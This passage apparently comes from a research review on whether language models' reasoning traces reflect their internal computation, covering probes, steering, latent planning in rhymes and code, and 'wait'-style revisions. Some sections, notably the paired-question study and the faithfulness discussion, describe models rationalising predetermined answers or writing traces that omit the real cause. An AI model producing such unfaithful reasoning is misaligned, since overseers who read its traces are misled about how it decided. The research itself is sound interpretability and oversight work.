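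With its trace switched off, Qwen3-4B flipped towards a tool call under steering in only 29 per cent of cases on When2Call, less than half the rate with the trace on. This is evidence against the idea that the model decides early and the trace has no effect on the decision, because removing the trace should then have made little difference. The steered trace may have helped to change the decision, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

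Both studies kept steering while the model wrote, instead of changing only the state before the trace. They therefore show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction the probe found, but not that the early state had already determined the outcome. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from biasing the answer tokens directly. An evaluator can rule this out by stopping the steering before the model states its answer. A stricter test would steer only at the last token of the prompt.

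### Following the answer through the trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared all three readings in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, many of which require only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, because the answer is represented differently at different points in a long trace. The researchers therefore used a probe that learns which of the tokens so far to weigh most heavily. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the outside reader.

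On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is confident of its answer and keeps writing without disclosing it. They measure this by how differently two accuracies rise over the trace:

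performativity = average of |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over a trace and the reader's from 0.35 to 0.90. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and performativity is the difference, 0.45. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it remained substantial on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. If the probe stays 15 points ahead of the reader throughout, the slopes are equal and performativity is zero. A low value therefore shows that the reader's accuracy rises about as fast as the probe's, but the model may still be ahead of the text.

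Stopping early provides the most practical evidence that much of the MMLU text was unnecessary. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's traces as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, they kept 97 per cent of the original performance and saved 68 per cent of the tokens.

They also asked whether inflection points, their term for backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the text, match changes in the probe's reading. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. In those traces, 2.0 per cent of steps were inflection points, compared with 4.5 per cent in the rest. Backtracking alone made up 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of steps, respectively.

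A difference of about two to one is much too small to support the abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. At a rate of 2.0 per cent, a 100-step trace would still contain two inflection points on average while the probe's reading hardly moved. Difficult questions might also cause both low confidence and more reconsideration, even if no individual "wait" reflects a specific shift in belief.

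Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple step-by-step relationship between shifts in the probe's reading and the points where the model reconsiders. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS 120B, the reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also varied considerably with the chosen window and threshold.

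A trace can still look like real deliberation when the answer was settled early. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence was above 90 per cent from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe's prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. An evaluator with only the text would have had little reason to treat these two traces differently.

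### When the model has to work the answer out

If a problem is too hard for the model to solve while reading it, there should be no early answer to find. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* with short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Examples in the prompt showed nine models how to write the solution: copy the equation for A, work out that B = 5, return to A, and get 6. The researchers used a separate probe for each token and layer to try to read the value of each variable.

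Before the trace, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B identified B in 50.5 per cent of problems and A in 17.9 per cent. During the trace, they identified both values with over 97 per cent accuracy, typically a few tokens before the model wrote them. Some problems contained a variable that the solution did not need, and the probes never reliably identified its value. When the researchers inserted activations from a run on a different problem within the trace, the model often gave that problem's answer, but inserting them within the problem statement had little effect.

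This is strong evidence that the model worked out the intermediate results as it wrote. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the examples prescribed the order of the steps and the model never had to choose to find B first. The researchers also kept the text of the trace fixed when they inserted activations, so they could not detect any influence that the problem statement has through the wording of the trace.

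Kudo and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Cox's to the tasks. Most of Cox's questions need only factual or common-sense knowledge, and on the exception, logical deduction, Cox's probes also struggled. The early readings fit this explanation well:

| Task | Probe's result before the trace | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms, social norms | AUC about 0.99 or higher | Cox and colleagues |
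| Whether to call a tool | AUC above 0.90 | Esakkiraja and colleagues |
| Statements about sport | AUC 0.81 to 0.96 | Cox and colleagues |
| Order of three objects | AUC 0.69 to 0.88 | Cox and colleagues |
| Arithmetic in two steps | 18 to 26% of answers right | Kudo and colleagues |

The arithmetic task differs from the others in format as well as difficulty, because the model must produce a digit instead of choosing an option. But the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond shows that difficulty matters even when the format stays the same. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter version their probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This agrees with the finding from experiments with corrupted steps that a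 step tends to have more effect when the task is harder for the model.

Training may matter too. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The early answer was hard to read except on the anachronisms task, and steering had almost no effect even there. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on their reasoning traces. But Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network's components, requires a different technique. Cox's null result may therefore be due more to the steering method than to how reasoning models work.

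### Asking the question both ways round

Evaluators without access to activations can look for answers that the model rationalises. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. The models were current in early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems.

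For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 traces, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, instead of comparing hemispheres.

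The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points (here it was 99 and 37 per cent), its answers to questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points, and that lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. A much larger budget slightly raised Claude's rate, partly because the model made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. When the researchers collected more responses from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

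Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different word order might lead the model to retrieve different facts, in which case the reasoning would produce the answer. They consider this less likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias towards "yes" or "no" before the trace. A low rate does not rule out pre-commitment either, because a model that has both locations stored correctly could settle on the right answer immediately, write a justification that has no effect on it, and still pass every time.

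### From decodable to decided

An early probe can predict the answer almost perfectly even if the model has not settled on it. The anachronism questions show this best. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the models changed only 2 to 14 per cent of their correct answers, so they evidently had an answer without the reasoning. But they changed 52 to 78 per cent when the trace was replaced with a similar one that implied the opposite answer. The researchers describe such answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that reasoning can still overturn them.

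Models rarely write a trace that argues against their first leaning, so in ordinary use the leaning and the answer nearly always agree. The probe can therefore have a high AUC either because the answer is already fixed and the trace has no effect on it, or because the leaning shapes a trace that then determines the answer. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by selecting traces in which the probe was confident at the start and resampling from a stated sub-goal. If different sub-goals lead to different answers, the sub-goals affected the answer even though the model already had a leaning. When a well-calibrated probe is 90 per cent confident, about one answer in ten will still differ from its prediction.

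Written steps can still be useful when the model has the answer early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compares the model to a good mathematics student who recognises the answer to an exam question at sight but still derives it, and then gives whatever answer the derivation yields. In the later results, for Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of 1.000 before the trace, yet the model was right 87.0 per cent of the time with a trace and 75.2 per cent without one. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used different prompts, but it suggests that a model can need the written steps to give an answer that a probe could already predict.

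A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A common assumption is that a trace meets this requirement if the question influences the answer only through the trace. The same account reports an objection by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who argues that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, and may not even be desirable. If a model knows the answer but makes a slip in its working, most users would want it to give the right answer anyway.

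A trace can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it alone, as when a model accurately writes out a calculation it has also done internally. An answer can also depend on a trace that leaves out the real reason. In the experiment that transplanted sentences from traces influenced by a hint, the text carried the hint's effect without mentioning it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also warns that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and other reasoning can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the two problems tend to affect different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when their initial leaning was strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak.

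A model can also be planning when it has already settled on an answer. If it already represents 8 × 4 and writes 30 − 25 because that leads to 8, it is planning. Confabulation may also fit this definition of planning, since the model seems to choose its false premises to suit the conclusion. In the arithmetic example, the stated sub-goal "Make 8" would be narration if it is worded as if the model were deciding at that point, but it would also be an accurate report of where the arithmetic is going. A probe for the answer can't separate these two roles, so the evaluator also needs probes for the intermediate steps.

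## Looking for later steps in the model's internal states

A probe for the answer may show that a model has settled on 8 × 4, but not whether it is already preparing to make 8 when it writes 30 − 25. To find an unwritten plan, the evaluator has to look for representations of later steps in the activations, then check that these representations influence the earlier steps. The second check is needed because later steps can be predictable without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 has a very predictable future, but it doesn't need a plan to count in twos.

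### Two criteria for an unwritten plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a test with two criteria. The test uses features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to identify. Each feature tends to represent one word or concept.

- Future-token encoding: while the model is choosing its next token, an active feature promotes a token that the model will write later. In practice, the later token has to be among those whose scores the feature raises most.
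- Precursor influence: if the evaluator subtracts the feature and lets the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later one changes, and the later one disappears.

A model that meets both criteria is planning. If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only just before the model writes that token, the model is improvising.

In one example, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has to write a Python function that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. Its code begins with `digits` and then calls `sort`. At the tab just before `digits`, a feature in layer 17 already promotes "sort". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with `max_num =` instead, did not sort the list, and failed the tests. The researchers conclude that the model wrote `digits` because it was about to sort them.

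The second criterion is easier to meet than it looks. Once the program begins with `max_num`, the rest will probably differ too, so the other two changes nearly follow from the first. The feature might also promote both "sort" and "digits" directly, without either choice depending on the other.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of alternative on a simpler task. They had Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made the models much better at it. Strengthening them had much less effect when all other features were frozen, so the noun features work largely through other features that select the article, as one would expect if the model chooses the article to suit the noun. Only the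 14-billion-parameter model consistently chose the right article.

Another example from Nainani and colleagues shows that weak cases can also meet the criteria. For the nth tetrahedral number, the model writes the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The earliest feature they count as planning the 2 is in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. If the description had the usual wording ("find the nth tetrahedral number"), the model had not yet read which number to compute, so the feature can hardly have represented a plan for this formula. The researchers do exclude cases as "can't say" when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

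The researchers applied the test to 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. The model planned in some tasks and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. The base model, without instruction tuning, also solved the tasks that involved improvising but did less well on those that involved planning. The researchers infer that instruction tuning refines planning already present in the base model.

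### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets suit this test because the rhyme is a later step that everyone can identify in advance. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) write in *What's the Plan?* that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its end. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word. Maar and colleagues note that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

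Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both criteria. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound seem to have combined with cues about compulsion ("had to grab").

Maar and colleagues wanted measures that would work on many models without the compute-intensive training of feature-finding networks. Their steering vector is again the difference between two average activations, here for the target rhyme and the original one. They add it at a single token at the end of the first line and count how often the second line ends in the target rhyme. They use a second measure, called regeneration, to test whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. They give the model only the second line, without its last word, and have it fill the gap. In one example,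 steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Without the first line, the model can only get to "light" from the words "bathed in a golden".

For questions, they steer the model from one noun to another, such as from "eye" to "heart", and check whether the article before it changes from "an" to "a". Steering changed rhymes, answers and articles in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Regeneration also produced the right rhyme more often than chance in every model. They conclude that implicit planning is universal.

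The steering result alone doesn't support that conclusion. In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line, but changing how the model represents that word is much like replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt. A model that improvises would also change its rhyme, because it would attend to the altered word when generating one. Steering at the line break is more informative because there is no word there to rhyme with, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

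Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same limit with activation patching. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run on a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completions switched to the other rhyme (the 95 per cent interval was wide, 48 to 78, because there were only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, even though probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in those models too. Their rhymes evidently still depended on the last word of the first line.

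Regeneration is better evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen obtained a largely negative result with a similar test. Steering their larger models to a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, compared with ordinary rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent. The steering also changed words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did.

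These results may be less contradictory than they seem. In Hanna and Ameisen's models, features for the rhyme's sound usually became active only near the end of the second line. In a few couplets, features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", led to phrases like "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering to two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens, and these mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Open models therefore seem to prepare a short phrase that leads into the rhyme, which may be enough for regeneration to beat chance. There is much weaker evidence that models plan a whole line from its first word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do.

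### How far ahead the encoding reaches

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a probe called Tele-Lens to measure how much information a model's activations contain about the rest of its reasoning trace. The probe passes an activation through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, so it can predict any word in the vocabulary. The researchers trained it to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the trace and the final answer. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks.

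The probe could mostly predict only a short way ahead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its top five predictions included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. It could predict further ahead on tasks where the trace follows a repetitive pattern.

One such task is Parity, in which the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The smaller model's trace goes through the digits one by one. After the fourth-, third- and second-last digits, the probe's probability for the right answer was 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit it was 0.97.

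Parity is a poor test of planning, which weakens Xu and colleagues' claim that the models are myopic. A person who intends to check every digit has a complete plan but can't know whether the count will be odd until they finish. The result therefore shows when the model computed the answer, not how far ahead it had planned the procedure. Tele-Lens also cannot detect a sub-goal that the model represents but never writes.

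The length of the trace is closer to a measure of the whole plan, and for most tasks the early activations predicted it poorly. The apparent exceptions were Parity and Subsum, which asks for the largest sum of a subsequence of numbers. In both, predicted and actual lengths agreed well in the smaller model. But a longer input leads to a longer trace in these tasks, so a probe that detects input length will do well. In Cycle, where the model has to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the length of the trace depends on the path between the points, not on the size of the input, and the agreement largely disappeared. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the first two results to a shortcut. Planning could still be partly responsible, since a model that intends to visit every digit also needs to represent how many there are, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

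Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe for a particular target. They compress groups of activations into a small set of codes and measure the information that two codes share:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often code a occurs together with code b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The codes share 1 bit if the later one is always predictable from the early one and has two equally likely values, and 0 bits if the early code gives no information about the later one. On artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text, the horizon depended on the task. The activations before the output contained information about tokens beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when local grammar was enough.

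They also tested whether models keep alternatives open, which they call branch awareness. The models' activations contained information about correct continuations that the models did not write, and the amount varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. This matters for revisions because a model that still represents "make 8" while it writes "make 29" has an alternative it could switch to. However, the method only gives averages over many inputs, so it can't show whether this happens in a particular trace. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The prompt already determines which continuations would be correct, so some of the information may be there because the model stored the problem, even if it never compared solutions.

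### Decoding a route before and after reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode whole sequences of actions. GPT-OSS-20B could see an entire grid with walls and had to move through it one step at a time to a goal square. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it started reasoning and just before it gave its first action. A decoder predicted the next ten actions from each set of activations. It predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones.

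They scored the decoder by prefix accuracy, the share of cases in which its first N predictions all match what the agent went on to do. The table shows the results for their best decoder.

| Actions that must all match | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

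Activations after reasoning gave better predictions than those before it for up to four actions, but worse ones from five actions on. Taken at face value, this means that the model forms a rough route while reading the grid, and that the written reasoning then settles the next move while information about later moves is lost. The model has little need to retain that information, because it only has to output one action.

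The same numbers could also arise if the model had not planned the route, because a decoder could work out part of it from a map of the grid held in the activations. Another probe could identify what was in each square with about 75 per cent accuracy before reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards, so the early activations contain a better map.

Random guessing is also a very weak baseline, because routes through a grid often run straight. Suppose the agent repeats its previous move 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Picking one direction at random and repeating it would then get all five actions right about 6.0 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴), not far below 7.3 per cent. The result for a single action is more reliable, and suggests that the model makes at least part of its decision during the written reasoning.

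The researchers also tried to change the agent's actions by patching in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or the token immediately before the action. Patching single layers at the tokens that separate prompt, reasoning and answer had no effect, although probes could decode the map there. The researchers leave open whether the decoded information causes the agent's behaviour.

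### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The decoders described so far look for a target that the researchers chose in advance. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces a list of words instead, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. It averages over a thousand ordinary texts:

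J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at this or a later token) / ∂(activation at this token and layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the model's output layer gives a score for every word. Averaging separates concepts that the model is generally ready to output from those that happen to affect its output in one context.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

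The "ant" direction might simply contain some of the number 6, so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. To take effect, the animal swap had to happen about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of each step (21, 42 and 49) reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

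These are silent intermediate steps, but a model that works out "spider" on the way to 8 is using an earlier result, not choosing a step because of a later one. A couplet in the same paper comes closer to planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to fit it, so this example meets both criteria of Nainani and colleagues, though it is only one example.

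The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero when the range was widest, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed. Accuracy on school-level mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that a model that writes down its intermediate steps has less need to hold them internally. If so, stated sub-goals can do work the model would otherwise do internally, as the text-as-plan reading requires.

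There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so we would expect them to affect the output. The researchers acknowledge this for verbal reports but consider the effect on silent reasoning less expected, and they have some evidence for this. They built separate probes for the unspoken concepts and split each into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The lens part explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. The ablation is less specific than the swap because it removes whatever is strongest at each token. It shows that these directions matter for two-step questions, but not that any of them represents a plan.

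The paper calls the lens approximate and incomplete. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes most sub-goals ("clear the blue block"). It yields little in the first third of the network, possibly because it doesn't work on those layers. Swaps also worked poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The lens is therefore least dependable for sub-goals like "make 8".

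### Controls for a probe

A probe with many adjustable parameters can score well without finding anything the model represents. Ma and Rui repeat Hewitt and Liang's warning that such a probe may simply memorise labels. To measure memorisation in a rhyme probe, the evaluator can assign each first-line ending a random rhyme family, use the same assignment in training and testing, and retrain the probe. Any accuracy above chance then comes from memorising which word has which label. In a hypothetical case where the probe scores 70 per cent with the real labels and 60 per cent with the random ones, most of its apparent success requires no information about rhyme. Shuffling the labels separately for every example measures only how well the probe does by knowing which labels are common.

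Shortcuts in the input need a different control because they are actually correlated with the label. Besides training a classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, the evaluator can collect many traces of the same puzzle in which the model states different sub-goals. Because the prompt is identical, the probe can distinguish the sub-goals only by what came after the prompt. The evaluator should hold back entire puzzles for testing, or the probe may learn which sub-goals are usual for each puzzle. Ma and Rui used ordinary text as another comparison. Their probes could identify a couplet's rhyme at the line break, about eight tokens early, but in ordinary text they predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

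Limiting a probe's capacity makes it harder for the probe to do the planning itself. In the grid world, a linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of the squares on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 75.7 per cent for a small neural network. The higher score may mean that the model stores its map in a complicated form, or that the neural probe reconstructs part of the map. Arghal and colleagues also compared action decoders with one, two and four layers. They argue that if the decoder were finding the route itself, the largest should do best, but the two-layer version did best. This is only partly reassuring, because the four-layer version may have needed more than the 3,000 routes they had for training.

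An intervention is still necessary because a model may not use a sub-goal that can be decoded from its internal states, as with the open models whose rhyme was readable at the line break but unused. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because information can reach the output by several routes. Patching one place may change nothing even if the model uses what is stored there. Before concluding that a model ignores a decoded sub-goal, the evaluator should also patch several layers and tokens together. As with steering, the control is a random patch of the same size.

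### Whether stated and internal sub-goals match

None of these studies compares a sub-goal a model states in its trace with one decoded from its activations. Arghal and colleagues used the agent's actions as labels, not the route it described in its reasoning. Collecting a key to open a door is a sub-goal in the ordinary sense, and their agent did this reliably on its way to the goal, but their map probe had no category for keys. Tele-Lens predicts the words of the trace but does not test whether they describe a plan.

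The closest evidence comes from models' very short reports. When Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the model's internal state, the model named rugby, so its answer depended on what it represented internally. Kudo and colleagues found similar evidence in arithmetic, where their probes read values shortly before the model wrote them. But neither task required the model to choose a sub-goal and act on it.

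Even a perfect match just before the model writes "make 8" would prove little. The lens detects what a model is ready to say, so it should show 8 at that point whether or not the 8 has any further role. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model broke its lines at the right width without the character count appearing in the lens. The count did appear when a question required it, so having to state something can evidently change what the lens shows.

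A better test would make the written sub-goal conflict with the internal one. The evaluator leaves "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" in the trace and, from the next token on, replaces the internal 8 with 35. If the model starts with 30 − 25, the text is probably guiding it, provided that the same swap changes behaviour when no sub-goal is written. If it starts with 30 ÷ 3, the internal sub-goal has overridden the text. The evaluator then repeats the swap before the model writes the sentence and checks whether the stated sub-goal changes together with the arithmetic. Because swaps work poorly on numbers, coloured blocks may be better than Countdown for a first attempt.

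## Judging whether a change of approach is a real revision

When a model writes "wait, let me try another way", an evaluator can't assume that anything has changed. The sentence could mean that the model adopts a new sub-goal, that its belief about the answer changes, that it would now give a different answer, or that its answer improves. Any of these can happen without all the others. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) includes a trace in which a small model calculates that an angle is −40°, remarks that it should be positive and answers 40. The answer changes and becomes correct, but the model only drops the minus sign and doesn't try another way.

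| Possible meaning | How to test it | In the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| New sub-goal | Compare the work before and after, or add a fact that puts the current sub-goal out of reach | After "Drop that", the steps lead to 8 and do not return to 25 + 4 |
| Changed belief | Read a probe, or force many answers, on both sides of the sentence | Solutions ending in a multiplication become much more likely |
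| Changed answer | Compare the most frequent forced answer on each side | 25 + 4 + 3 gives way to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 |
| Better answer | Score the answers, and compare them with attempts that did not change course | The new expression uses all four numbers |

A model's belief can change while its answer stays the same, for example when the share of forced answers that agree rises from 60 to 90 per cent. The change may not coincide with the sentence that announces it, as *Reasoning Theater* found for backtracking. A model can also switch methods and still make the same kind of mistake, so *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tests whether an attempt made after reflection fails with the same category of error as the first.

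A forced answer may reflect work done after the interruption. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that models often continue reasoning in the answer itself after someone closes their trace, which can make the answer up to ten times longer. The evaluator can reduce this risk by starting the final expression for the model, so that the model has to complete it immediately.

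### How often models change course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way to free one of them. They saved a copy of the model every 50 training steps. Each of 20 copies then attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), for a total of 723,200 traces. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

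A trace counted as containing a shift if it had a phrase such as "wait" or "this fails because" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its approach. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but pairs of humans agreed with each other only 70 per cent of the time. The method also misses any change of approach that the model doesn't announce.

Shifts occurred in 6.31 per cent of traces across all the trained models, and they did not become more frequent with training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were correct 2.57 per cent of the time, compared with 16.44 per cent for the rest. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. According to their detailed results, about 5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics contained a shift, and these were much less accurate than the others. (The main text gives a rate of at most 0.25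 per cent for the same model, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

They define an "Aha!" moment more strictly. It belongs to one problem and one saved copy of the model, and has three conditions:

- Every earlier copy almost always failed on the problem.
- Every earlier copy rarely shifted on it.
- In the current copy, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ, so traces with a shift are correct more often than traces in general by at least a chosen margin δ.

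By this definition, 1.79 per cent of samples qualified. This figure is weak evidence of how often revisions work, because the first two conditions exclude every problem that the model could already solve or on which it often changed course. The third condition is easy to meet by luck with only eight attempts. In each of the paper's five mathematical examples, one attempt in eight contained a shift, and only that attempt was scored as correct, which gives a gain of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

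Two of those five should not have counted as correct, but the automatic scoring evidently accepted them. One gives −1/8 for sin³ 18° + sin² 18°, although both terms are positive, and the other gives −1/27 for a sum of absolute values.

Even the "spontaneous" shifts were partly prompted. The crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when a check failed, and they included a worked example. In the example, a first attempt at the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" fails, and a second attempt splits the answer into IN and SOLE. The same clue was among the test problems. In one trace that the paper presents as an "Aha!" moment, the model copied the revision as well as the answer, repeating the example's recovery almost word for word.

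### Whether the shifts cause the errors

Rush Hour accounts for about 83 per cent of the shifts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. Pooling the tasks therefore makes shifts look much worse than they are. When Rush Hour is excluded, accuracy is about 15 per cent for traces with a shift and 28 per cent for traces without one. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than those without (20.1 against 9.6 per cent), although copied examples may have contributed to that.

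In mathematics, attempts with a shift did 18.35 percentage points worse than attempts without one. The gap fell to 8.31 points in a statistical model that compares attempts at the same problem, so more than half of it seems to come from shifts being more common on hard problems. *First Try Matters* (2025) found roughly the opposite pattern in eight models, which reflected more on easier problems. The two results are compatible because that study counts everything a model writes after its first candidate answer as reflection, which can include checks that change nothing.

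The remaining 8.31 points still do not show that shifts do harm, because some attempts at the same problem start better than others. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 60 it starts with a sound method, keeps it, and gets 50 right. In the other 40 it starts with a method that cannot work. It abandons that method in 20 of them and gets 5 right, and it keeps it in the other 20 and gets none right. Attempts with a shift are then correct 25 per cent of the time and those without 62.5 per cent (50 of 80), even though the model only recovered from a bad start when it changed its method.

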